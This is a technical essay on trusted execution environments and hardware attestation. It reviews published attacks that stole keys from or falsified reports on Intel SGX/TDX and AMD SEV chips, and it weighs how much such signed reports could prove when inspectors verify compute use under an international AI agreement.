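# Broken trusted execution environments and the value of hardware attestation as evidence

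## What a hardware attestation says and how it can be false

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from whoever runs the machine. Demand for it came largely from cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server can encrypt its records in transit and on disk, but an ordinary processor must decrypt them to work on them, and anyone in control of the machine can then copy them. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the TEE as a way to separate the cloud provider that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it, and the customer who controls the data.

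Customers cannot inspect the provider's machines in person, so chips with a TEE also produce attestations. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which software it loaded and in what configuration. The signed document is called the attestation report, or a quote in Intel's terminology. The host is the party that owns and operates the machine, and the verifier is the party that checks the report and decides what to believe.

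Some proposals for verifying agreements on AI would use this mechanism. A state that had promised to train only certain kinds of model could have its data centres sign reports about the software they run, and the other parties could check the reports. A cloud provider usually has little to gain by cheating its customers, but under such an agreement the host is the party under suspicion. Researchers have broken attestation on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware and on the security chips in ordinary PCs, and in some cases they extracted the signing keys. How much a signed report can still prove depends on how the hardware produces it and which step failed.

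### One attestation, step by step

Attestation uses cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Even a slight change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. The holder of a private key uses it to put a digital signature on a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature.

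AMD's design, SEV-SNP, makes a good worked case. It protects a confidential virtual machine, meaning a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how one starts. The host's hypervisor, the program that launches and schedules virtual machines, hands over the initial contents of memory page by page to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon. For each page the Secure Processor computes

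new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Every digest thus takes in the one before it, and the same pages loaded in another order, or at other addresses, give a different result. The last digest is the measurement: a hash of the software loaded at launch. In a typical launch it covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's start-up options.

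Next the verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine passes it to the Secure Processor in a 64-byte field whose contents the virtual machine controls. The Secure Processor assembles a report of about one kilobyte containing the measurement, the 64 bytes, an identifier for the chip, and settings such as whether debugging is allowed. It signs the report with the attestation key, which in AMD's case the chip derives from a root secret fixed at manufacture. Because the nonce is new, the host cannot reuse an old report.

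The verifier must next establish whose signature is on the report. AMD uses a root key to sign an intermediate key for each family of processors, and uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for each chip. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to its owner. The verifier starts from its own stored copy of AMD's root public key and checks each signature down to the one on the report. Asad and colleagues insist on the stored copy because a verifier that downloads the root key each time could receive a fake one. The verifier also checks AMD's revocation list, a public list of certificates that should no longer be trusted.

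A valid signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, assuming nobody else has the key. The verifier must also check that the nonce matches, debugging is off, and the measurement equals the expected value. The verifier has to compute that value beforehand by building its own copy of the software, and a single timestamp the compiler leaves in a file will change it.

The report also carries a security version, which shows how up to date the chip's firmware and microcode are (microcode is the low-level code that implements some of a processor's instructions). When AMD fixes a flaw in either, verifiers can raise the minimum version they accept and reject machines without the fix. Asad and colleagues write that the newest AMD report format also records which mitigations were active at launch and at the time of the report, because newer firmware does not by itself show that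 a given protection is on.

### The main kinds of hardware

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is the oldest TEE design considered here. It protects an enclave, an isolated part of a single application, and leaves the operating system outside.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects confidential virtual machines. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage signing procedure. First, Intel's TDX module measures the virtual machine, and the processor attaches a short authentication code to the result. Then a special SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, checks that code and issues the signed quote. TDX therefore inherits SGX's weaknesses, and an attacker who steals the right key from SGX can forge TDX quotes too.

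AMD introduced SEV-SNP in 2021 with its third generation of EPYC server processors. Earlier versions of SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that changes or replays the encrypted contents.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate chip, or firmware in the main processor, that stores keys and certificates. It is not a TEE because it does not run the owner's programs. As the computer starts, each stage of the boot software records a hash of the next stage in the TPM, which can later sign the collected hashes. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* explains that chip makers use common reference code from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard.

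Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area from the processor to the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the computation in AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with TDX. The GPU boots into a confidential state, the hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, and the verifier checks both a TDX quote and a separate report from the GPU. Nvidia has its own hierarchy of keys for the GPU report.

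### What a report leaves out

The fields that Asad and colleagues list for the current AMD report don't include a clock reading. In a live exchange, the nonce limits when the report could have been signed, because the chip must have signed it after the verifier chose that number and before the answer arrived. When someone checks an archived report a year later, neither limit holds unless a party the verifier trusts chose the nonce or logged the report on the day. This also makes backdating possible, in which someone uses a stolen key to sign a record that claims an earlier date.

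The report also has no field for location. It normally identifies the chip, but that chip could be in any building. Some cloud providers don't want to reveal which processor a customer is using, so AMD offers them a different signing key whose certificates omit the chip's identifier. A report signed with that key shows that some genuine AMD chip ran the software, but an inspector trying to count chips learns very little from it.

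The largest gap is that the measurement does not cover programs the virtual machine reads from disk or downloads after launch. Designers can narrow this gap by measuring a kernel that checks the hash of any disk it opens. But a measurement only identifies software and does not show that the software is sound. If the image contains a backdoor, the hardware will still measure and sign it, and the verifier can discover the backdoor only by studying the code.

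### Four ways a report can mislead

A report can also pass every check described above and still mislead the verifier through a stolen key, a false measurement, a relay or a later alteration.

Someone who has stolen the private key can write a report on a laptop, without any TEE, using any measurement and any nonce, and the signature will be valid. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates the worst case, a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from AMD's "Milan" generation of EPYC processors. Asad and colleagues point out that the holder of that secret can forge reports for any security version on the affected chips. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect a verifier, because the forger can enter the latest version number. The remedy is revocation, which requires someone to know of the theft.

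Even if the key never leaves the chip, a report can be false because the host can make the hardware sign a measurement that doesn't match the software it loaded. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this to TDX in *DDRop* with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between processor and memory to read or alter the traffic. Their interposer, built from about $159 in parts, drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They launched their own virtual machine, overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one, and received a valid report for software that was not running. *Mior* (2026) achieves a similar result on SEV-SNP with software alone, by redirecting the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls while the machine is setting up its protections.

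In a relay, the inspector receives a true report from the wrong machine. An inspector sends a nonce to a server in a declared hall, and the host forwards it to a second server that does run the approved software, then returns that server's report. The nonce is fresh and the signature is valid. The inspector can detect the relay from the chip identifier only if they had already recorded which chip is in which server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work on the same weakness in internet connections, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. His group tested seven ways of binding a report to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped a client from verifying a legitimate server and then encrypting its data to a malicious one. The problem affected real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing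 in WhatsApp. Asad and colleagues describe a similar binding, in which the report includes a hash of the connection's key, and conclude from it that the connection ends inside the attested machine. Sardar's results are a reason to want more evidence for that conclusion.

An attestation report describes a virtual machine's launch, so it remains correct even if the machine is altered later. De Meulemeester and colleagues used their interposer to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode while it ran, which opened an interface for reading and writing its memory. Each attempt had an even chance of success. They copied the memory's contents and then restored the original settings, and the machine's attestation status never changed. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that requires no interposer. A malicious hypervisor could use it to corrupt the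 stack pointer, the register that holds the location of a running program's working data. AMD has released mitigations. An ordinary bug in the attested software can also let the host alter the machine after launch, if the host knows of the bug and can send the input that triggers it.

Some of these failures cast doubt on more reports than others. A false measurement, a relay or a later alteration requires the host to interfere with particular machines or messages at the time, and it casts doubt on the reports from that episode. A stolen key casts doubt on every report it could have signed, whatever the report's date and wherever the chip is.

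### What the vendors undertake to resist

Many of the attacks begin with someone opening the server, and vendors promise little protection against that. A threat model states which attackers a system is designed to withstand. AMD's, as Asad and colleagues describe it, assumes that the hypervisor is hostile but that the party housing the machine won't carry out invasive physical attacks. In most data centres, the same company runs the hypervisor and houses the machine. *SEV SNP*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, does claim protection against "offline" physical attacks such as cold boot, in which a thief reads the memory chips after the power goes off. Offline attacks do not include probing the memory bus of a running machine.

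The vendors have kept that position as the attacks have become cheaper. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), since "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel (2025) had written about two slightly earlier attacks on older memory that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and it planned no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept the same position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025).

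AMD sometimes defends against attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places another attack that requires physical access outside the threat model, but lists firmware updates against it as an extra layer of defence. AMD's firmware also now checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and records the completed check in the attestation report. The memory encryption itself is harder to repair. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor. Intel's older consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack by encrypting the same data differently on every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

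Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. Vendors have a fair reply for commercial clouds, where a large provider has guards, contracts and a reputation to lose, and a customer can weigh those. Intel in effect makes this point when it advises anyone who relies on a report to understand how well the platform is physically protected. The reply fails under an agreement between states, because the guards work for the state being checked. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways to install their board, and a government that owns the data centre would not need to compel anyone. If a vendor ships no fix, the verifier also cannot require a newer security version.

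### How an AI agreement might use such reports

An agreement might allow a state to use a certain cluster only for training code that it has declared. The inspecting body would receive the declared program, build it, and compute the measurement that each server should produce. Chantasantitam and colleagues have built much of the rest of such a system in PAL\*M, whose intended users include regulators. PAL\*M runs on TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The confidential virtual machine hashes the training operation, the dataset and the resulting model, adds the GPU's own attestation, and binds these into the TDX quote, so the verifier doesn't need to see the data or the model. Training programs usually read their data in random order, so PAL\*M uses a type of hash that doesn't depend on order. PAL\*M's overhead stayed below 11% for common operations. Confidential mode adds its own overhead, which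 Asad and Grunseid put at 10 to 13% for training on eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs.

In PAL\*M, whoever orders the job supplies the nonce, and the verifier may see the quote only afterwards. If the host ordered its own jobs, it would choose its own nonces, and the quotes would not establish when they were produced. This part of the design would have to change so that the inspecting body issues the nonces itself, at times the host cannot predict.

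With that change, a good quote from each server would be evidence that the declared program ran on the declared data and produced a particular model. The inspectors would need more evidence to verify the word "only" in the agreement. A quote from one server contains no information about the server next to it, or about what the same server did in the hours between two nonces. The inspectors would therefore need a count of the chips from some other source, and records that account for each chip's time. They would also need a rule for missing reports, since whoever controls the hypervisor can always withhold one and blame a fault. PAL\*M's threat model also excludes an attacker who taps the memory bus or physically swaps the GPUs, and the cluster's staff could do either during routine maintenance.

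## Intel SGX: attestation keys stolen by software, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2022, several research teams extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using only software that ran on them. Intel had designed SGX to withstand a hostile operating system, so its threat model included such attackers. However, its documentation made enclave developers responsible for preventing side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from effects such as timing. The attacks made this division of responsibility unworkable because they could read an enclave's memory no matter how carefully developers had written its code.

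### Where SGX kept its attestation key

SGX chips of this period left the factory with two secret keys, a root provisioning key and a root seal key. Intel kept a copy of only the provisioning key. As van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues explain in *SGAxe* (2020), an enclave written by Intel used the provisioning key to identify the chip to Intel's servers, then obtained a private attestation key through a protocol that hid the key even from Intel. The enclave encrypted the attestation key, and the operating system stored the encrypted file on disk.

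The encryption uses a sealing key, which the processor computes from the root seal key, the security version and the identity of whoever signed the enclave. Intel also signs the quoting enclave, which can therefore get the same sealing key from the processor, decrypt the file and sign quotes. The host has an encrypted copy of the attestation key on its own disk and lacks only the 16-byte sealing key, which appears briefly in the quoting enclave's memory whenever the enclave signs a quote. Anyone who can read that memory at the right moment can decrypt the file and copy the attestation key.

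An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can easily forge quotes. A genuine quoting enclave signs a measurement only if it comes with a valid authentication code from the processor. That check is part of the enclave's software, so the attacker can write a version that omits it. Van Schaik and colleagues did this by editing Intel's published source code. Their program ran outside SGX and would sign any measurement.

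### Foreshadow

Foreshadow was the first attack to read any SGX enclave directly without relying on a weakness in the enclave's own code. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, explain how it used speculative execution. A modern processor starts instructions before earlier ones have finished, and if it turns out that some should not have run, it discards their results. The discarded instructions can still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Data in the cache takes less time to read than data in main memory, so an attacker can tell what is in the cache by timing reads precisely.

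SGX normally gives a dummy value to any outside program that tries to read enclave memory. Van Bulck and colleagues found that the processor applied this protection only after checking a table that the operating system controls. If the attacker marks the enclave's page as absent in that table, the read fails at this check. But before the failure takes effect, the processor passes the data to the next instructions if it is in the innermost cache. These instructions use the secret byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 slots in the attacker's memory to load. The processor then cancels these instructions, but the chosen slot stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each slot, and the fastest one reveals the value of the byte.

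The attack works only on data already in the innermost cache, but SGX provides a way to put it there. Because protected memory is scarce, the operating system may move encrypted enclave pages to ordinary memory and bring them back later. When a page returns, the processor decrypts it and leaves the readable contents in the cache. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore read a whole enclave page by page while the enclave is idle and none of its code can respond.

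In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted keys from Intel's own quoting enclave and from its launch enclave, which decides which other enclaves may start. They tested the keys by launching unauthorised enclaves and forging quotes, which Intel's attestation service approved. A later survey of SGX attacks found that an attacker can often recover attestation keys from vulnerable machines reliably and in seconds.

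According to the researchers' website, *Foreshadow*, a group at KU Leuven reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second group, from Israel, the United States and Australia, reported it independently on 23 January. The public learned of it in August. If two university groups could find the flaw within three weeks of each other, a state with a serious interest in SGX could plausibly have found it too. The attack leaves no trace in ordinary log files, and someone who controls the operating system can edit the logs anyway. An inspector who examined a vulnerable server afterwards would have had little chance of finding out whether its key had leaked.

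Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its Core processors with SGX at the time, but not its Atom chips. A software patch could not protect enclaves, because the attacker might control the operating system that would apply it. The conference slides by Van Bulck and colleagues list three measures that could protect them: microcode that empties the innermost cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave, switching off hyper-threading (which lets two programs share one processor core and its cache), and hardware changes in later chips. Intel also has a procedure for renewing attestation keys after such a fix.

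### One key for a whole group of chips

Intel's signature scheme at the time, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), made each theft worse. EPID is a group signature scheme. Intel assigns many chips to a group, each chip gets its own private key, and one public key verifies signatures from all of them. A verifier learns that some chip in the group signed a quote but not which one. This keeps the services a PC contacts from recognising its owner, but it also lets a thief with one key pass for any chip in the group. Van Schaik and colleagues put the size of a group in the millions.

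They illustrate the danger with Town Crier, a system that supplies outside data to programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Town Crier guards against a compromised machine by consulting several. An attacker with one stolen key could fake enough machines to outvote the honest ones. An inspector counting attested servers in a data centre would face the same problem, since one key could sign for many servers that did not exist.

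The Foreshadow paper somewhat overstates the risk in saying that one compromised machine could erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem. Besides its fully anonymous mode, which Intel did not recommend by default, EPID had a mode in which a verifier could recognise quotes signed with the same key. Each quote also named its group, and each group corresponded to a type of processor and a microcode version, so a key stolen from one group could not sign for another.

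Revocation under EPID depended on whether Intel had the stolen key. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, the 2022 survey better known as SGX.Fail, set out how it worked. Every signature contains two values, B and K, related by

K = B^f

where B is random and f is part of the signer's private key. Nobody can feasibly work out f from B and K. If the key leaks publicly, though, a verifier can raise B to the power f and see whether the result equals K. A match shows that the leaked key made the signature. The same test works on an old signature, so investigators who obtained a stolen key could pick out every archived quote it had signed. They could not tell from this which quotes came from the owner and which from the thief.

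If Intel knew that a signature was fraudulent but did not have the key that produced it, it instead put the signature's B and K on a list. Every chip in the group then had to prove, each time it signed, that its own f had not produced them. Each entry added about 5 milliseconds to signing and 3 to verification. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that 720,000 entries would slow one attestation to an hour. An attacker could buy that many cheap processors at $50 each, extract their keys and disable attestation for the group for about $36 million. Intel had designed the scheme for a small number of compromised machines.

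### SGAxe

Intel responded to Foreshadow and the attacks that followed it with microcode that overwrote leaky parts of the processor, and with new chips that had built-in fixes. SGAxe got past both by building on CacheOut, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. Data leaving the innermost cache passes through a small holding area, the line fill buffer, which Intel's microcode overwrote whenever the processor switched between programs. After the overwriting, CacheOut pushes the victim's data out of the cache and into the buffer, then reads it through a second flaw.

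Van Schaik and colleagues targeted a Core i9-9900K, from a generation with hardware protection against Foreshadow, running the latest versions of the microcode and the quoting enclave. They switched on one processor feature that is off by default, as a hostile host could, and disabled the built-in graphics chip because of a known flaw. Intel's attestation server rated the machine as trusted.

The sealing key was hard to steal because the quoting enclave erases it immediately after use. The researchers blocked access to the memory page containing the code that the enclave needed next, which halted the enclave before it could erase the key, and they never let it resume. A recent Intel change meant to harden enclaves against a different attack happened to create a convenient point at which to halt the enclave.

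In five runs, the researchers correctly read an average of 148.6 of the 176 bytes they wanted, or 84%, without knowing which bytes were wrong. They could correct the errors because the encryption algorithm, AES, expands its key into ten "round keys", and each byte of a round key can be computed from two others. By looking for bytes that were consistent with one another, they recovered the whole sealing key within seconds on an ordinary laptop, then decrypted the attestation key.

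The researchers filled the measurement field of their forged quote with the words "This enclave should not be trusted". Intel's server replied "OK" and signed the reply, as it always did, so that third parties could check the result later. Anyone who kept that reply would have a genuine Intel signature on a false statement. The researchers also used the stolen key to pass off a second computer, which had failed attestation because of its graphics chip, as the first one.

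A newer version of Intel's service would have returned a response saying that the enclave might need additional software hardening. This would have helped a verifier little, because the service then returned the same response for nearly every Intel machine. The messaging service Signal, which used SGX to match users' contacts without seeing them, already accepted that response as passing.

The researchers had told Intel in October 2019, and the first results about CacheOut and SGX became public on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June. For more than four months, the leak was public while Intel's attestation service continued to approve fully updated machines.

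### ÆPIC Leak

ÆPIC Leak, published in August 2022, exploited a fault in how processors handled the APIC, the component that delivers interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle an event). Software reads the APIC's settings as if they were memory locations, with unused gaps between them. *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* explains that reading the gaps sometimes returned data left over in the processor's cache. The attacker did not need speculative execution, or to reconstruct the data from timings, because the processor returned it as the ordinary result of a read. The researchers found ways to bring enclave memory into the cache, and could then dump any enclave's memory and registers, including the keys of the quoting enclave.

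The leak had gaps of its own. It exposed three quarters of every second cache line (a cache line is the block in which a processor moves data). For AES keys this was enough. If w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the four words of a round key, the leak gives all but w₀. The algorithm builds each later word by combining the word before it with the corresponding word of the previous round key, so an attacker can run the step backwards:

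w₀ (round n+1) = w₁ (round n+1) XOR w₁ (round n)

where XOR is a simple bitwise operation that undoes itself. Van Schaik and colleagues used this relation to take a sealing key, and then the attestation key, from a Rocket Lake server. The original ÆPIC Leak work had not covered that type of chip.

The survey sorts the attacks by the processors they affect. ÆPIC Leak, for example, affected only recent chips, which were immune to Foreshadow and SGAxe. The table below lists the attacks most relevant to key theft, including CrossTalk and MMIO Stale Data, which can expose sealing keys as the processor produces them.

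| Attack | Published | Chips of 2015–2017 | 2018–2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Yes | No | No | No |
| CacheOut (used in SGAxe) | 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | No | No | No | Yes |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intel fixed the flaws it learned of, and newer chips resisted the older attacks. But every generation in the survey had a flaw that could expose its keys, and some of these flaws were discovered years after the chips went on sale. A quote from a fully updated machine was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared when the verifier accepted it.

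### SGX.Fail: how long broken machines stayed trusted

Fixes also took a long time to reach users. Because SGX does not trust the operating system, its microcode updates had to come through the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Each manufacturer had to test and release its own version, and owners usually had to install it by hand. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six serious SGX flaws. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix one of the flaws on a particular product.

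The typical manufacturer took 52 days after publication to release fixes for half its products. HP was fastest, at 25 days, and Lenovo slowest, at 125. These figures understate the delay because the researchers counted only products that eventually received a fix, and they don't measure whether owners installed it. For comparison, the survey cites earlier work on ordinary software, in which 78.8% of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public.

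Intel's attestation service was supposed to warn verifiers by marking vulnerable machines as out of date, but after ÆPIC Leak it took months to do so. Intel disclosed that flaw and the related MMIO problems on 9 August 2022, and two months later affected machines still had trusted status. Intel had planned to change this by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after disclosure. When van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for several popular servers and desktops. Until then, a verifier could follow all of Intel's advice and still accept quotes from machines whose keys anyone could extract with the published technique.

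The researchers showed the consequences on Secret Network, a blockchain with encrypted contents and a market value of about $150 million in October 2022. Its developers had played down the danger in a white paper, writing that most theoretical attacks on TEEs "happen within research labs". Every computer in the network held the same 32-byte master key inside an SGX enclave, and the key had not changed since the network began running encrypted programs in September 2020. A new computer received a copy once it passed attestation.

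Users believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the network's documentation required a server feature missing from the chips in the original attack. The researchers bought a Rocket Lake server that had the feature, joined the network and received the master key, all with Intel's approval. They did not need the deposit of about $35,000 required for computers that propose new blocks. They then used ÆPIC Leak to extract the master key from their own enclave. The key could decrypt every transaction ever recorded on the network, but for ethical reasons they decrypted only their own. It exposed balances and transfers, but the network's design prevented anyone holding it from altering records or stealing funds.

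Secret Network stopped admitting new computers and then worked with Intel to identify and exclude the groups of chips vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. It needed Intel's help because Intel does not publish which group numbers correspond to which chips and microcode. The developers also planned to move to a new master key, which could protect future transactions, but anyone who had copied the old key could still read earlier ones.

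CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs, kept the decryption keys in SGX. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that CyberLink accepted machines already marked as out of date because it was impractical to make ordinary customers install BIOS updates. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to take the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They ran CyberLink's key-downloading enclave as a normal program outside SGX and used a short Python script to sign the quote. CyberLink's server sent the disc keys, and the researchers could then play a disc in a free video player on a Linux computer without SGX.

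The researchers thought CyberLink would probably keep accepting old machines, since refusing them would shut out paying customers. Intel had by then dropped SGX from its consumer chips. Inspectors under an AI agreement could be stricter than a company selling a video player, and refuse every machine marked as out of date. But the Secret Network case shows that this protects them only if the vendor updates its markings promptly.

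### The 2024 root key announcement

In August 2024 the security researcher Mark Ermolov and colleagues announced that they had extracted SGX root keys from an older Intel chip. Intel replied that the researchers had physical access to a machine that lacked fixes for long-known flaws, and that the keys they obtained were still encrypted. Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, also concluded that the encrypted keys were unusable, though his employer, Mithril Security, had built a product on SGX and so had an interest in reassuring its customers.

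Foreshadow and SGAxe each got Intel's attestation service to approve a forged quote. The announcement is much weaker evidence of a working break, because nobody can forge a quote with a key that is still encrypted. If someone did decrypt the keys, though, updates would not repair the damage, just as they would not for AMD's root secret. Intel's servers identify a chip by its root provisioning key, so a thief who had that key could impersonate the chip and request a new attestation key after each update.

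## AMD SEV: from one stolen key to the root secret

Intel could issue a chip a new attestation key after repairing a flaw, but AMD had no such procedure for the first version of SEV, on its "Naples" EPYC server processors. Each chip computed its attestation key from a root secret that the factory had permanently burned into its fuses. The key never changed, so a stolen one stayed useful for as long as the chip existed. AMD later tied the key to the firmware's security version, but researchers have defeated that protection twice, in 2021 with voltage faults and in 2026 with software alone.

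### A key for the life of the chip

The AMD Secure Processor starts from the boot ROM, a small, unchangeable program built into the chip. The boot ROM loads the Secure Processor's operating system from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature on it. That operating system checks and loads the SEV firmware, which handles attestation. In early SEV, the chip's fixed key certified shorter-lived keys instead of signing measurements directly. The firmware used these shorter-lived keys to send the measurement to the customer over a protected channel.

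Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found a flaw in the operating system's signature check that let them load their own SEV firmware. AMD had already corrected the flaw, but the boot ROM accepted any version AMD had ever signed for Naples, so a host could reinstall the flawed one. On some motherboards, this could be done without opening the server. The researchers extracted the fixed keys from three processors and used them to sign the title of their paper. The signatures verify against AMD's certificates.

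With one such key, a host could run a customer's virtual machine unencrypted, read everything in it, and still pass attestation. Buhren and colleagues point out that a cloud provider might do this just to save money, because encrypted virtual machines cannot share identical pages of memory. The key also endangered servers with sound firmware. If the customer permits it, SEV lets a host move a running virtual machine to another server. The sending chip encrypts the memory for any recipient with a valid AMD key, so an attacker with a key from another chip could pose as the recipient and decrypt the memory.

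Customers could require a minimum version of the SEV interface, but this did not protect them. The firmware reported its own version, and the chip used the same key for every version, so a thief with the key could claim any version. AMD told the researchers that it could burn a fuse setting to make chips reject the old signing key and the flawed firmware signed with it. The researchers checked ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even this step would have left already stolen keys valid. The researchers concluded that no software update could repair Naples, and proposed that future chips compute the key from both the secret and the firmware version.

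### The versioned key

AMD adopted a design of this kind for SEV-SNP, starting with Milan. The chip now derives a different attestation key for each security version. AMD calls it the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. The derivation rests on a chain of hashes:

seed(i − 1) = Hash(seed(i))

Security versions run from 0 to 255. The chain starts at seed(255), which is in effect the root secret, and hashing each seed gives the seed for the version below. Anyone who has a seed can therefore compute the seeds for all lower versions, but can't feasibly reverse the hash to find those for higher versions.

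Suppose the firmware has security version 20. The boot ROM starts from seed(255), hashes it 235 times to reach seed(20), and passes on only what the firmware needs for that version. It also blocks access to the root secret until the next restart. If attackers break this firmware and steal seed(20), they can hash it repeatedly to get every earlier seed, down to seed(0). They cannot get seed(21), because that would require reversing the hash function. Once AMD fixes the flaw and raises the version to 21, the updated chip signs with a key the attackers cannot compute. A verifier that requires version 21 or later will reject their forgeries.

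Someone who steals a seed can therefore derive the seeds for all older versions, but not for newer ones. AMD intended this, so that an up-to-date machine could sign as an older version for compatibility. But a thief with seed(20) can also sign as every version the chip ran in earlier years, which matters for archived reports.

On Milan the chip repeats the procedure for the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, each with its own version number. At each handover it hashes the seed once more with a block of zeros in front, which keeps one component's hash chain separate from the next. Verifiers have to check all the version numbers. An attacker who breaks an old bootloader controls everything that loads after it and can claim version 255 for the SEV firmware and microcode, but cannot raise the bootloader's own version number. AMD (2023), in its November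 list of server vulnerabilities, told verifiers to require at least version 3 for Milan's bootloader and 9 for its SEV firmware, along with a minimum for the microcode. An attacker with only the bootloader's seed(2) would fail that check however high the other numbers were.

### Voltage faults

The protection assumes that attackers cannot run their own firmware under a high version number. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) ran such firmware by attacking the boot ROM while it was running.

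The boot ROM reads AMD's public key from the flash chip and compares the key's hash with a value stored in the ROM. The researchers replaced AMD's key with their own and signed their own firmware with it. Normally the comparison would fail and the processor would stop, so they briefly lowered the Secure Processor's supply voltage during the comparison, which can make a circuit miscalculate or skip an instruction. When the timing and depth of the drop were right, the boot ROM accepted their key and loaded their firmware.

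They used a microcontroller (about $30), a flash programmer (about $12) and some wiring to the motherboard. Each attempt took about three seconds, and the microcontroller reset the machine after each failure and tried again, making around 1,100 attempts an hour. With tuned settings, 0.197% of attempts succeeded on a Naples chip, 0.173% on the next generation, Rome, and 0.129% on Milan. Buhren and Krachenfels give average waits of 13.5 minutes for Naples and 46.5 minutes for Milan, though successes came irregularly, so an attacker could wait longer. Preparing the Milan system took them less than four hours.

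The versioned key was meant to limit the damage on Milan, but it failed because the version number is a field in the firmware file's header. The attackers had signed the file themselves, so they could write any number there, and they chose 255. The boot ROM therefore applied no hashes and output seed(255), from which they computed the Milan chip's attestation key for every possible combination of versions. They also extracted the fixed keys of the Naples and Rome chips, which predate the versioned design.

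Buhren and Krachenfels say the weakness exists because AMD bound the key to the version number the firmware reports instead of to the firmware's contents. They propose including a hash of the firmware in the key derivation, so that an attacker's program would produce a key that matches no AMD certificate. But every update would then change the key, even updates unrelated to security, and machines could no longer sign as an older version.

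Guards at a data centre offer little protection against this attack, because the attacker can work on any AMD processor, including one bought for the purpose. A server's owner can also tamper with working machines. The microcontroller fits inside a standard server case, and the attestation reports look normal because altered SEV firmware doesn't change a virtual machine's measurement.

AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* later described a workaround in which a cloud provider checks each report against a list of trusted keys. Buhren confirmed that this would work, but stressed that it did not repair the flaw and required customers to trust the provider. AMD declined to comment. Under an AI agreement, the inspecting body could hold the list instead and reject reports signed with keys from chips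 bought elsewhere. The list would not protect against the theft of keys from the listed chips, since the host has those chips in its own server halls.

### The root secret by software alone

AMD could class the voltage attack as physical and therefore outside its threat model. In May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a way to recover the same secret without physical access. Their paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describes how one attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the researchers' code on the Secure Processor and a second, BadFuse, uses that code to recover the root secret.

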